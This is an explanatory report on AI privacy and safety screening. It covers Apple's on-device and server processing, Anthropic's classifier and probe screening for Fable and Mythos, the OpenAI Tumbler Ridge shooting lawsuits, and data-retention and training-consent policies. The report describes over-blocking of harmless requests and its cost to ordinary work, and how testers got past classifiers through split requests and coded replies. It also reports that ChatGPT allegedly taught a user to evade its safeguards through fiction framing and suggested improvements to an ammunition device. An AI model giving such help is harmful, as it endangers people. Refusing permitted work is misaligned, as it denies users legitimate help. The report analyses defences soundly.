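Apple Intelligence, the company's name for its AI features, works on the iPhone 15 Pro, every iPhone from the 16 on, and iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later. Apple (2026) limits Core Advanced to fewer devices. In June these were the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max; iPads with an M4 chip or later and Macs with an M3 or later if they have at least 12 GB of memory; and the M5 Vision Pro headset. Other supported devices run only Core, as Apple staff confirmed to a developer in *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*.

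The standard iPhone 17 has 8 GB of memory and doesn't qualify. On such devices, many features work only through Apple's servers and run more slowly, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second go*. A request that stays on one person's phone may therefore go to Apple's servers if someone else makes it on a cheaper iPhone.

### Which requests leave the phone

Apple gives examples of what runs on the phone and what runs on servers, but it doesn't publish a full list. In its privacy notice of September 2026, Apple says that a model on the device selects priority notifications. When someone creates a picture in the Image Playground app, the phone sends the description to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of servers for AI requests. Questions about current events may go out to the web.

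Siri AI uses models both on the device and on servers. The index it uses to search a person's messages, emails and photos stays on the device, but when a server model answers, the device presumably has to send the relevant passages with the question.

Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said the goal is to send each request to the model that gives the best and fastest response, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). The goal as he stated it doesn't include keeping data on the phone. Apple relies on the design of its servers to protect data that leaves the phone, and says the servers don't store requests or let Apple read them.

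In apps from other developers, the on-device model doesn't pass hard requests to the server model by itself. The app has to select the server model, which takes a one-line code change, so the developer decides where a user's text goes.

### What the user can find out

Users can usually find out where a request went only afterwards. The privacy settings include a report of requests that the device sent to Private Cloud Compute. On a Mac, the report covers the last 15 minutes by default, or the last seven days if the user chooses, and the user has to export it as a file to read it. Few people are likely to check it regularly. When staff at the news site 9to5Mac checked theirs in the early days of Apple Intelligence, the reports were empty. The site said this was because they either rarely used the features or used ones that the device could handle.

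9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features* describes a permission prompt that appears before certain tools, such as the shape generator in Apple's office apps, send data to Google's cloud. Users can also test any single feature by switching off the internet connection, as EFF suggests, to see whether it still works.

The new Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them between a person's devices through iCloud, Apple's online storage service. When a request goes to Private Cloud Compute, Apple may record its approximate size, the feature used and the time taken, but not its content or the account it came from.

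Apple kept more data from the older Siri. According to Apple's February 2026 notice *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, the company stored transcripts of requests for up to two years, and could keep the small share its staff reviewed beyond that. It filed the transcripts under a random identifier that changed several times an hour, so they weren't tied to a name. The notice predates Siri AI, and it is unclear how much of it still applies.

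### Other phones and computers

Apple's smaller model is a typical size for a phone in 2026. Flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola can run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. By 2025, Google's Chrome browser also had a small built-in model, Gemini Nano, and Microsoft's Copilot+ line of Windows PCs had Phi Silica.

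Core Advanced stores far more parameters than these but activates no more than 4 billion at once, so its advantage is the larger set of parameters it can draw from. Others are trying to fit larger models on phones by compressing them more. In July 2026 the startup PrismML released Bonsai 27B, which it says fits on an iPhone (Hall, 2026, *PrismML releases Bonsai 27B, claiming first major AI model of its size*). At 4 bits per parameter, its 27 billion parameters would take 13.5 GB, more than the 12 GB of memory in an iPhone 17 Pro, so PrismML must be using far fewer bits or keeping part of the model in storage.

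## Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2: one model offered with two levels of screening

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one language model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. The two cost the same, so the benefit of applying is fewer blocked requests.

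Anthropic sells the model this way because the same knowledge can be useful or dangerous. For example, Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen. A program often can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one based only on the text of a request. Vetting customers gives Anthropic information that the text doesn't contain.

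### Why the weights stay on the server

Fable and Mythos differ mostly in the separate programs that run alongside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, states that the two products have identical weights. Anyone who obtained Fable's weights would therefore also have Mythos and could run it without screening. Customers, including those who buy Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, send requests and get replies but never receive the weights.

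Hosting also lets Anthropic change the screening after release, whereas Mistral can't withdraw or repair the copies of Large 4 that people have already downloaded. Anthropic changed its screening repeatedly in 2026. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards on most dangerous requests. Within about three weeks, a jailbreak had prompted US export controls and Anthropic had suspended both models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable came back with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. In August Anthropic loosened the biology screening, which had stopped many harmless questions.

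### From the prompt to the account

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, gives a detailed design for this kind of screening in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable's classifiers build on Anthropic's earlier classifiers but cover more subjects.

Screening can start with the prompt, before the model writes anything. Anthropic's older system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Testers got past them by breaking a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by getting the model to reply in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt. The newer system checks the prompt and reply together. Attacks that get past screening also tend to make the model's answers worse. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus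 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% under one attack and 32% under another.

The next check uses the model's internal activity. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of numbers from inside the model, *w* and *b* are values set by training the probe, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe takes little extra computation because the model has already calculated *a*. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Only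 whoever runs the model can see *a*, so a company that checks messages from outside can't use a probe.

The probe keeps scoring while the model writes its reply, because an answer can begin harmlessly and become dangerous later. It averages its scores over neighboring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. If the average gets too high, the system sends the exchange to a classifier that uses more compute, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the job, and combines the two scores. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

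When one of Fable's classifiers flags a request, the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. In most Claude apps, the substitute is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The last step is action on the account. OpenAI staff review suspected child sexual abuse only after a classifier flags it, and the company bans offenders. In November 2026, it added warnings in ChatGPT for people who try to find abusive material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI will also remove the conversation and pause the account for 24 hours. After repeated violations, OpenAI can close the account or notify the authorities.

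### Computing costs and wrongful refusals

Screening used to require a lot of extra computing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed for inference. They also led to 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs a year later. They measured security by the number of serious weaknesses testers found, meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

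| Design | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks on prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

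The last figure for weaknesses is rough because it is based on a single discovery in about 198,000 attempts. If the older system added about as much computing as the 2025 paper reported, the newest one adds less than 1%.

Most of the saving comes from running the expensive classifier less often. If the first check costs *c₁* per exchange, the second costs *c₂*, and a share *p* of exchanges goes on to the second, then:

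average cost = c₁ + p × c₂

The small first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so with *c₂* set to 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, so its average is about 0.055. That is about an eighth as much, as Cunningham and colleagues also report.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. The older system refused 0.073% of traffic in this comparison, far below the 0.38% reported in 2025, so the new design probably didn't cause most of the apparent drop. The third design also refused less traffic than the fourth. All these percentages include requests the system was right to refuse, so the share of wrongful refusals is lower.

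Fable's broader screening interferes more often. At the June launch, Anthropic said only that the screening was triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many messages, so that limit isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table. Constantin reported that the over-blocking had become a running joke by August, and Anthropic's changes cut the biology interventions by about 85%. Anthropic acknowledged in the Fable 5.1 system card that the classifiers would still block some harmless requests as a safety margin.

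Some of these interventions make the model measurably worse at ordinary work. The programmer paddo noted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a coding test because of its cybersecurity safeguards, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also attributes to the safeguards. These are different tests, so they don't show whether the problem shrank between versions.

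### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose a company receives a billion messages and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. If its classifier catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will flag 9,000 harmful messages and about 1 million harmless ones.

- Harmful messages: 1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10,000
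- True alarms: 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000
- False alarms: 999,990,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real, and the classifier still misses 1,000 harmful messages. These numbers are illustrative, but a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues tuned several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce false alarms, but the classifier would miss more harmful messages.

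A company can act on an alarm immediately if a mistake does little damage. A biology student whose question is wrongly sent to a weaker model gets a slightly worse answer, and the company doesn't need to keep the text. Closing an account or contacting the police is much more serious, and with these odds it would be reckless to do either without checking. A person or a program has to reread the message, so the company has to store it. At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 16,800 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work, to check the million or so alarms.

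A second classifier can reduce that work. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, reviewers would have about 18,000 messages to read, and nearly half would be harmful. But both classifiers may flag the same innocent message. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers, which is one reason to combine different kinds of classifier.

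The example justifies keeping the flagged messages, about 0.1% of the traffic, for a while, but it doesn't explain why a company would keep the other 999 million.

### Patterns across many chats

Anthropic's main argument for keeping everything, which OpenAI also makes, is that misuse can span many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also consist of many small tasks that look harmless on their own. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the example of stolen passwords, which are hard to spot without knowing how the account is normally used.

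An account's history can also make the alarms much more accurate. Suppose the billion messages come from 5 million accounts with 200 messages each, and 1,000 of those accounts sent ten harmful messages each. If the company reviews only accounts with at least three alarms, it will catch practically all 1,000. About 5,700 innocent accounts will also reach three by chance, so roughly 15% of the reviewed accounts will have sent harmful messages, whereas under 1% of the flagged messages are harmful. In practice the result would be worse, because false alarms are concentrated in certain accounts, such as that of a security researcher who may set off the classifier every day.

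That method requires storing only a count of alarms per account, which takes up far less space than the conversations and reveals much less. But with only a count, the company can't connect pieces of an attack that never set off an alarm, or search old traffic after it discovers a new technique. Anthropic also uses stored data to find and reduce false positives. These are good reasons to keep text for a limited time. Anthropic keeps Fable and Mythos data for 30 days by default, and longer for safety investigations or legal obligations.

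The provider doesn't have to hold that history. In September 2026, a month after OpenAI previewed a similar system, Anthropic announced one that stores the records in a business customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software looks for suspicious patterns and alerts the customer's staff, so Anthropic employees don't need to read anything. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by November 23, businesses could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

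Banks helped design this system, and it suits a bank whose employee has lost a password. It seems weaker when the customer is misusing the model, because the alert goes to the customer. Anthropic keeps some protection against such misuse. According to its *Covered Models*, real-time classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement still apply to all traffic under a temporary arrangement that lets some customers use Fable with no stored data.

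Individual subscribers don't have the same choice. Anthropic told them in June that the 30-day rule changed nothing for them, because the company already kept their conversations for safety.

### OpenAI's image classifier

Screening for images of child sexual abuse has the same problem of rare targets and many false alarms. Companies can recognize known images by comparing a digital fingerprint of each upload with a list, but that doesn't work for new images, including those made with AI. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for such images and announced it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. It developed the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of this material in the United States. The classifier can also indicate whether an image may be AI-generated.

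In a test on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9). Staff would look at at least 48% fewer innocent images, which matters both to the people who uploaded them and to the reviewers.

Doubling the accuracy of a flag doesn't necessarily make it reliable. In the example of a billion messages, doubling it would raise the share of true alarms from 0.9% to 1.7%. Abuse material may be less rare among images than in that example, and some early users had much better results. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These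 figures don't measure the same thing, since a high-confidence flag is more likely to be right than an ordinary one.

OpenAI offers the classifier free to organizations it approves. According to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, a group that makes free moderation software, these organizations must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. So even a company that uses the improved tool has to keep a suspicious image long enough for someone to check it.

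### Checks on the user's own device

All of the basic checks can run on a user's device instead of in a data center. When Simon measured Apple's on-device model on a Mac, separate safety-screening models were running alongside it. Apple also uses safety models for particular languages. Apple controls the iPhone's operating system, so an ordinary user can't simply remove a check built into it. Developers of other apps could include a small open classifier, and a probe would add almost no computation to a model that is already running.

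Screening on the device can block a request or show a warning without sending a message to anyone. The device could also keep its own history and look for patterns in it. For example, a homework helper can refuse to discuss certain subjects with a child without a company storing the child's questions.

But anyone who has the weights and can run them in software they choose can leave out the checks, or change the model itself to remove its safety training. A locked operating system makes this harder, but it doesn't protect models that are openly available to download. The developer also has no user accounts to suspend and can't compare activity across thousands of separate computers.

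How much this matters depends on what the model can do. A phone model that summarizes email is of little use to someone planning a cyberattack, so checks on the device are probably enough. Anthropic found in tests that Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker help that they couldn't find elsewhere. That is a much stronger reason to keep a model on a server, though it will weaken if similarly capable models become available to download. Anthropic's classifiers also look for attempts to copy Fable by training another model on its answers, partly because someone could release the copy without safeguards.

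## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: when a company reports a user

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for messages about gun violence. Staff reviewed the conversations and closed the account but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

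Van Rootselaar had opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned her first. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to law enforcement.

In April, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines (2026), printed his letter. On April 29, victims and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California. Their claims include negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, and product liability, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). People who were at the school during the attack, including students, teachers and a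 principal, filed 30 more lawsuits on September 2. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

The province sued OpenAI on September 21. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province wants the company to pay for the recovery, including replacing the school. The province also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

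### What the two sides dispute

OpenAI agrees that it detected the account, had people review it, closed it and made no report. It disputes most of the rest.

The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that executives overruled them. A complaint quoted in Bond (2026), *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, blames Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him. It does so "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiffs believe but can't yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the claim that Lehane was involved was "absolutely false" and that the investigators report to Kwon. His denial leaves open whether the investigators recommended a report. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered one,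 and about a dozen employees took part in the debate, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*.

Nobody has shown that a report would have prevented the killings. It would have reached the police about eight months before the shooting, but they, like OpenAI, might have found no specific plan to act on. Unlike OpenAI, though, the police can visit a home, talk to a school and check for guns. Whether a report would have made a difference depends partly on what the messages said and what the police already knew about the family.

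The parties also disagree about ChatGPT's role. The magazine *Mother Jones*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. The chatbot also reportedly praised an ammunition device she had made on a 3D printer and suggested improvements. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot that often refuses can still help at other times.

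OpenAI's defense also includes a detail that seems to hurt it. The company says that in fall 2025, after a series of cautious replies, Van Rootselaar complained about the new version of ChatGPT and then cut her use by more than 90%. OpenAI had closed her first account in June, so those replies were presumably on the second, which it says it discovered only after the shooting. If so, the model was recognizing dangerous requests while the system meant to alert staff failed to identify a banned user.

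### The conversations in court

Both sides need the stored conversations, the plaintiffs to argue that OpenAI knew enough to act and OpenAI to count refusals. Before the province sued, OpenAI had refused to give it the chat history, according to British Columbia's attorney general (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

OpenAI then asked the court to keep the excerpts in the lawsuits secret, citing the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits what providers may disclose. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), Corley noted that the RCMP hadn't asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She did allow the parties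 to black out instructions for making weapons and references to third parties. The complete logs are still under negotiation.

A conversation can therefore become public after the user dies, and the company that stored it may be unable to prevent this.

### One threshold for a ban and another for the police

OpenAI can close an account for breaking its rules, which forbid threats and planning violence, among other things. Reviewers can usually decide this from the messages alone. Reporting a user to the police requires judging what the user will do next. In 2025 the test for a report was whether reviewers saw "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. Van Rootselaar's account qualified for closure, but OpenAI judged that it did not meet the test for a police report.

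Setting a higher threshold for reporting a user to police than for banning one is reasonable in principle, because a ban harms a user much less than a visit from armed police. But a ban also warns the user, and may lead a dangerous one to open another account or switch to another company's chatbot. In this case, the ban stopped OpenAI from seeing the user's activity and gave nobody else a reason to investigate.

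O'Leary's letter of February 26, 2026, described a looser test for reporting users to the police. OpenAI still looks for an "imminent and credible" risk, but the user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. OpenAI had begun revising the criteria several months before the letter, so the change wasn't purely a response to the shooting. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

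The current process has several stages, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026):

1. Classifiers and other automated tools flag a conversation or account.
2. Trained staff read it in context, including the surrounding conversation and earlier behavior, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. For a small number of cases, investigators assess the risk using a fixed set of criteria.
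4. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

The second stage depends on stored conversations.

OpenAI has also added steps that fall short of calling the police. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. On October 30, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on hurting another person, and that it may pause the account if this happens repeatedly (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

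In 2025 OpenAI said it would not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. The distinction between self-harm and threats to others is hard to apply when someone may pose both risks. Corley's order describes Van Rootselaar as a user who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

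### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that it didn't disclose a figure for any earlier quarter, the countries involved, the number of arrests or the number of conversations it had reviewed. An increase next quarter could mean that more users are dangerous, that detection has improved or that the threshold for referral has dropped.

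OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, over 300 times the rate of police referrals for violence. In the same six months, governments made 146 requests for the content of conversations. At those rates, OpenAI volunteers information about possible violence nearly three times as often as governments request conversation content.

To support its claim of success, OpenAI linked to two news stories. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only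 his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

The case may turn out to be a prevented murder or a serious mistake, and it is hard to tell which from only one side of the conversation. A message that looks like a plan might be an answer to the chatbot's question, or part of a story the user was writing with it.

OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It hasn't committed to including the outcomes of referrals, which would be the most useful data.

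### What the law requires

Several laws already push companies to watch for danger in what users write or upload. The laws on companion chatbots mostly concern harm to the user.

| Law | In force since | What it requires | Does the company have to tell the authorities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Reasonable efforts to detect talk of suicide or self-harm, and referral of the user to crisis services | No |
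| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | A protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and referral to crisis services | Only yearly statistics, from July 2027 |
| US federal law on child sexual abuse material | 2008 | A report of any apparent material the company knows about | Yes, through NCMEC |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | February 2024 | A report when a hosting service suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Yes |

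Neither state law was in force in June 2025, and neither would have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. Both apply to "companion" chatbots, a term California defines broadly enough that ChatGPT probably counts, while New York's definition is narrower. To comply, a company needs software that examines what users write, but it doesn't need to keep an archive, since even the yearly report California requires needs only a count of referrals.

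The federal law on abuse material requires companies to report what they find but doesn't require them to search for it. The European rule is the closest to a duty to report a planned shooting, but it also depends on what the company knows, and the same act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. Lawyers can argue about whether the rule covers a private exchange with a chatbot, since the act defines hosting as storing information at a user's request.

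Canadian federal ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting and later called the meeting "disappointing". The promises in O'Leary's letter were voluntary, while the court order that British Columbia wants would bind only OpenAI. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. He supports requiring them to report violent threats.

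Without a specific statute, the lawsuits depend largely on general negligence law. American courts usually don't hold people responsible for failing to stop someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's highest court held that a therapist may have to protect someone a patient threatens. OpenAI argues in its motion to dismiss that it has no such duty. It filed the motion weeks before the full text became public on December 7, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

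The comparison with a therapist is imperfect. A therapist has met the patient and chosen to treat them, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and may know little about a given user beyond an email address. But OpenAI employs people to assess threats and says publicly that it will notify the police in serious cases. The plaintiffs can also argue that its chatbot took part in the conversations.

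The court may not decide this question. In September, OpenAI asked it to dismiss the cases so that plaintiffs would have to sue in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The company argued that local courts are best suited to decide matters of local law and policy (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

### Should a company report what it sees?

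People who favor reporting can point out that OpenAI already reads some conversations to enforce its own rules. Once a trained employee has seen what looks like a plan to kill people, most of the harm to the user's privacy is done, and staying silent does little to undo it. The company may also be the only one who knows. A friend or teacher who heard the same thing would probably feel obliged to tell someone, and it is hard to see why a company that learned of it through a chatbot should do less.

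Privacy advocates worry more about what happens to everyone else. Someone who is frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because they aren't ready to tell a person. If they expect a report, they may tell nobody, and the chatbot can't suggest help. When OpenAI's policy drew attention in 2025, Futurism noted that it seemed to conflict with Altman's call for the kind of privacy people have with a therapist or lawyer. Novelists, researchers and angry teenagers also write about violence, and most of them are harmless. A company that searches private conversations and passes suspicions to the state is acting as an informant, and it can change its criteria without a vote or a judge's approval.

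A simple calculation helps explain the disagreement. Let *p* be the chance that a user will attack someone, *s* the chance that a report would prevent the attack, *L* the harm of the attack and *C* the harm of reporting someone who wouldn't have done anything. A report does more good than harm if:

p × s × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken police visit, and a report would prevent one attack in five. Reporting a user is then worthwhile if *p*, the chance that the user will carry out an attack, is above about 0.5%. If OpenAI reported 200 people who were right at that threshold, about 199 would be harmless. If a mistaken report instead led to weeks in jail, and that were 50 times as bad as a visit, the threshold would rise to 20%.

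So a company could be right to report someone who will probably never hurt anyone, if the police respond carefully. It should be much more cautious where they don't. OpenAI's silence about the countries involved is therefore a serious omission. The formula also leaves out people who stop seeking help because they fear being reported. That harm is hard to measure because these people don't leave a record.

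The case for reporting seems strongest when staff have already read the messages and believe the threat is real. If the plaintiffs are right about what the investigators recommended, OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025. That reasoning gives much weaker support for scanning more conversations or keeping them longer, because each extension adds mostly harmless people to those whose messages are scanned or stored.

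### Why looking can increase liability

When a company reads users' conversations, it creates evidence of what it knew. In a separate lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI employees read the shooter's messages and debated calling the police.

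In a similar case in California, an anonymous woman says OpenAI closed her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human team reviewed it the next day and restored it. The chats included one titled "Violence list expansion", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Without the human review, the woman would have less evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger.

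In the column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, South Korean lawyer Jeong (2026) calls it a paradox that a company that uses software and staff to look for dangerous conversations can carry more responsibility than one that never looked. The reason is that a court may treat the company that looks as the party in control of the risk. Under a related rule in American law, someone who takes on the job of protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly, at least if the carelessness made things worse or people were relying on them.

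Jeong notes that under South Korean law, a company may have to defend itself against accusations of breaching privacy if it voluntarily discloses a user's conversations, and may face a negligence claim if it doesn't.

These rules give companies some bad incentives. A company that fears negligence suits may report weak suspicions to protect itself. Another may avoid human review, or choose a design that prevents it from reading messages at all. That design could be good for privacy, but a company might choose it mainly to avoid knowing about danger. Laws that require some detection, such as New York's, reduce the advantage of not looking. A law could also protect companies that follow a reasonable procedure in good faith, whether or not they call the police.

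Jeong advises companies to settle in advance who decides whether to report a user and how to weigh the specificity of a threat, the identity of a target and the time left. They should also keep a tamper-proof record of the reasons for each decision. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, such a record from June 2025 could establish who decided against a report and why.

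## Anthropic's 2025 change of terms and what users can control

Companies also keep conversations to train new models on them. Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on them only in limited cases. An older version of its *Privacy Policy* allowed training on a chat if Anthropic's safety systems had flagged it, or if the user had reported it or opted in.

On August 28, 2025, Anthropic asked everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train its models on their chats and their sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it would keep this data for five years if the user agreed and 30 days if the user refused. The change didn't apply to business, government or education customers, or to developers who use Claude through its API.

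New users chose when they signed up. Existing users saw a pop-up and had to answer by a deadline to keep using Claude. Anthropic originally set the deadline for September 28, as Loizos (2025) reported in *Anthropic users face a new choice*, but moved it to October 8.

The new terms covered new chats and any old ones a user resumed. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company may use the entire conversation, so adding one message to a chat from 2024 could make all of it available for training.

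### Consent by default

Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic could now train on chats unless the user turned the setting off. Both descriptions are fair, since everyone had to respond to the pop-up, but anyone who accepted the new terms without changing the setting also agreed to training. Many people accept updated terms out of habit, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they wanted to share their conversations.

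Anthropic said the data would improve Claude's coding, reasoning and other skills, and make its safety systems less likely to flag harmless chats. Loizos called the change "massive" and asked what had prompted it, but Anthropic only pointed to its blog post.

Competition was probably part of the reason Anthropic changed its terms. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared what the privacy policies of six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) said about collecting and using chats, using questions based mainly on California's privacy law. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. The data could include health information, biometric data and uploaded files.

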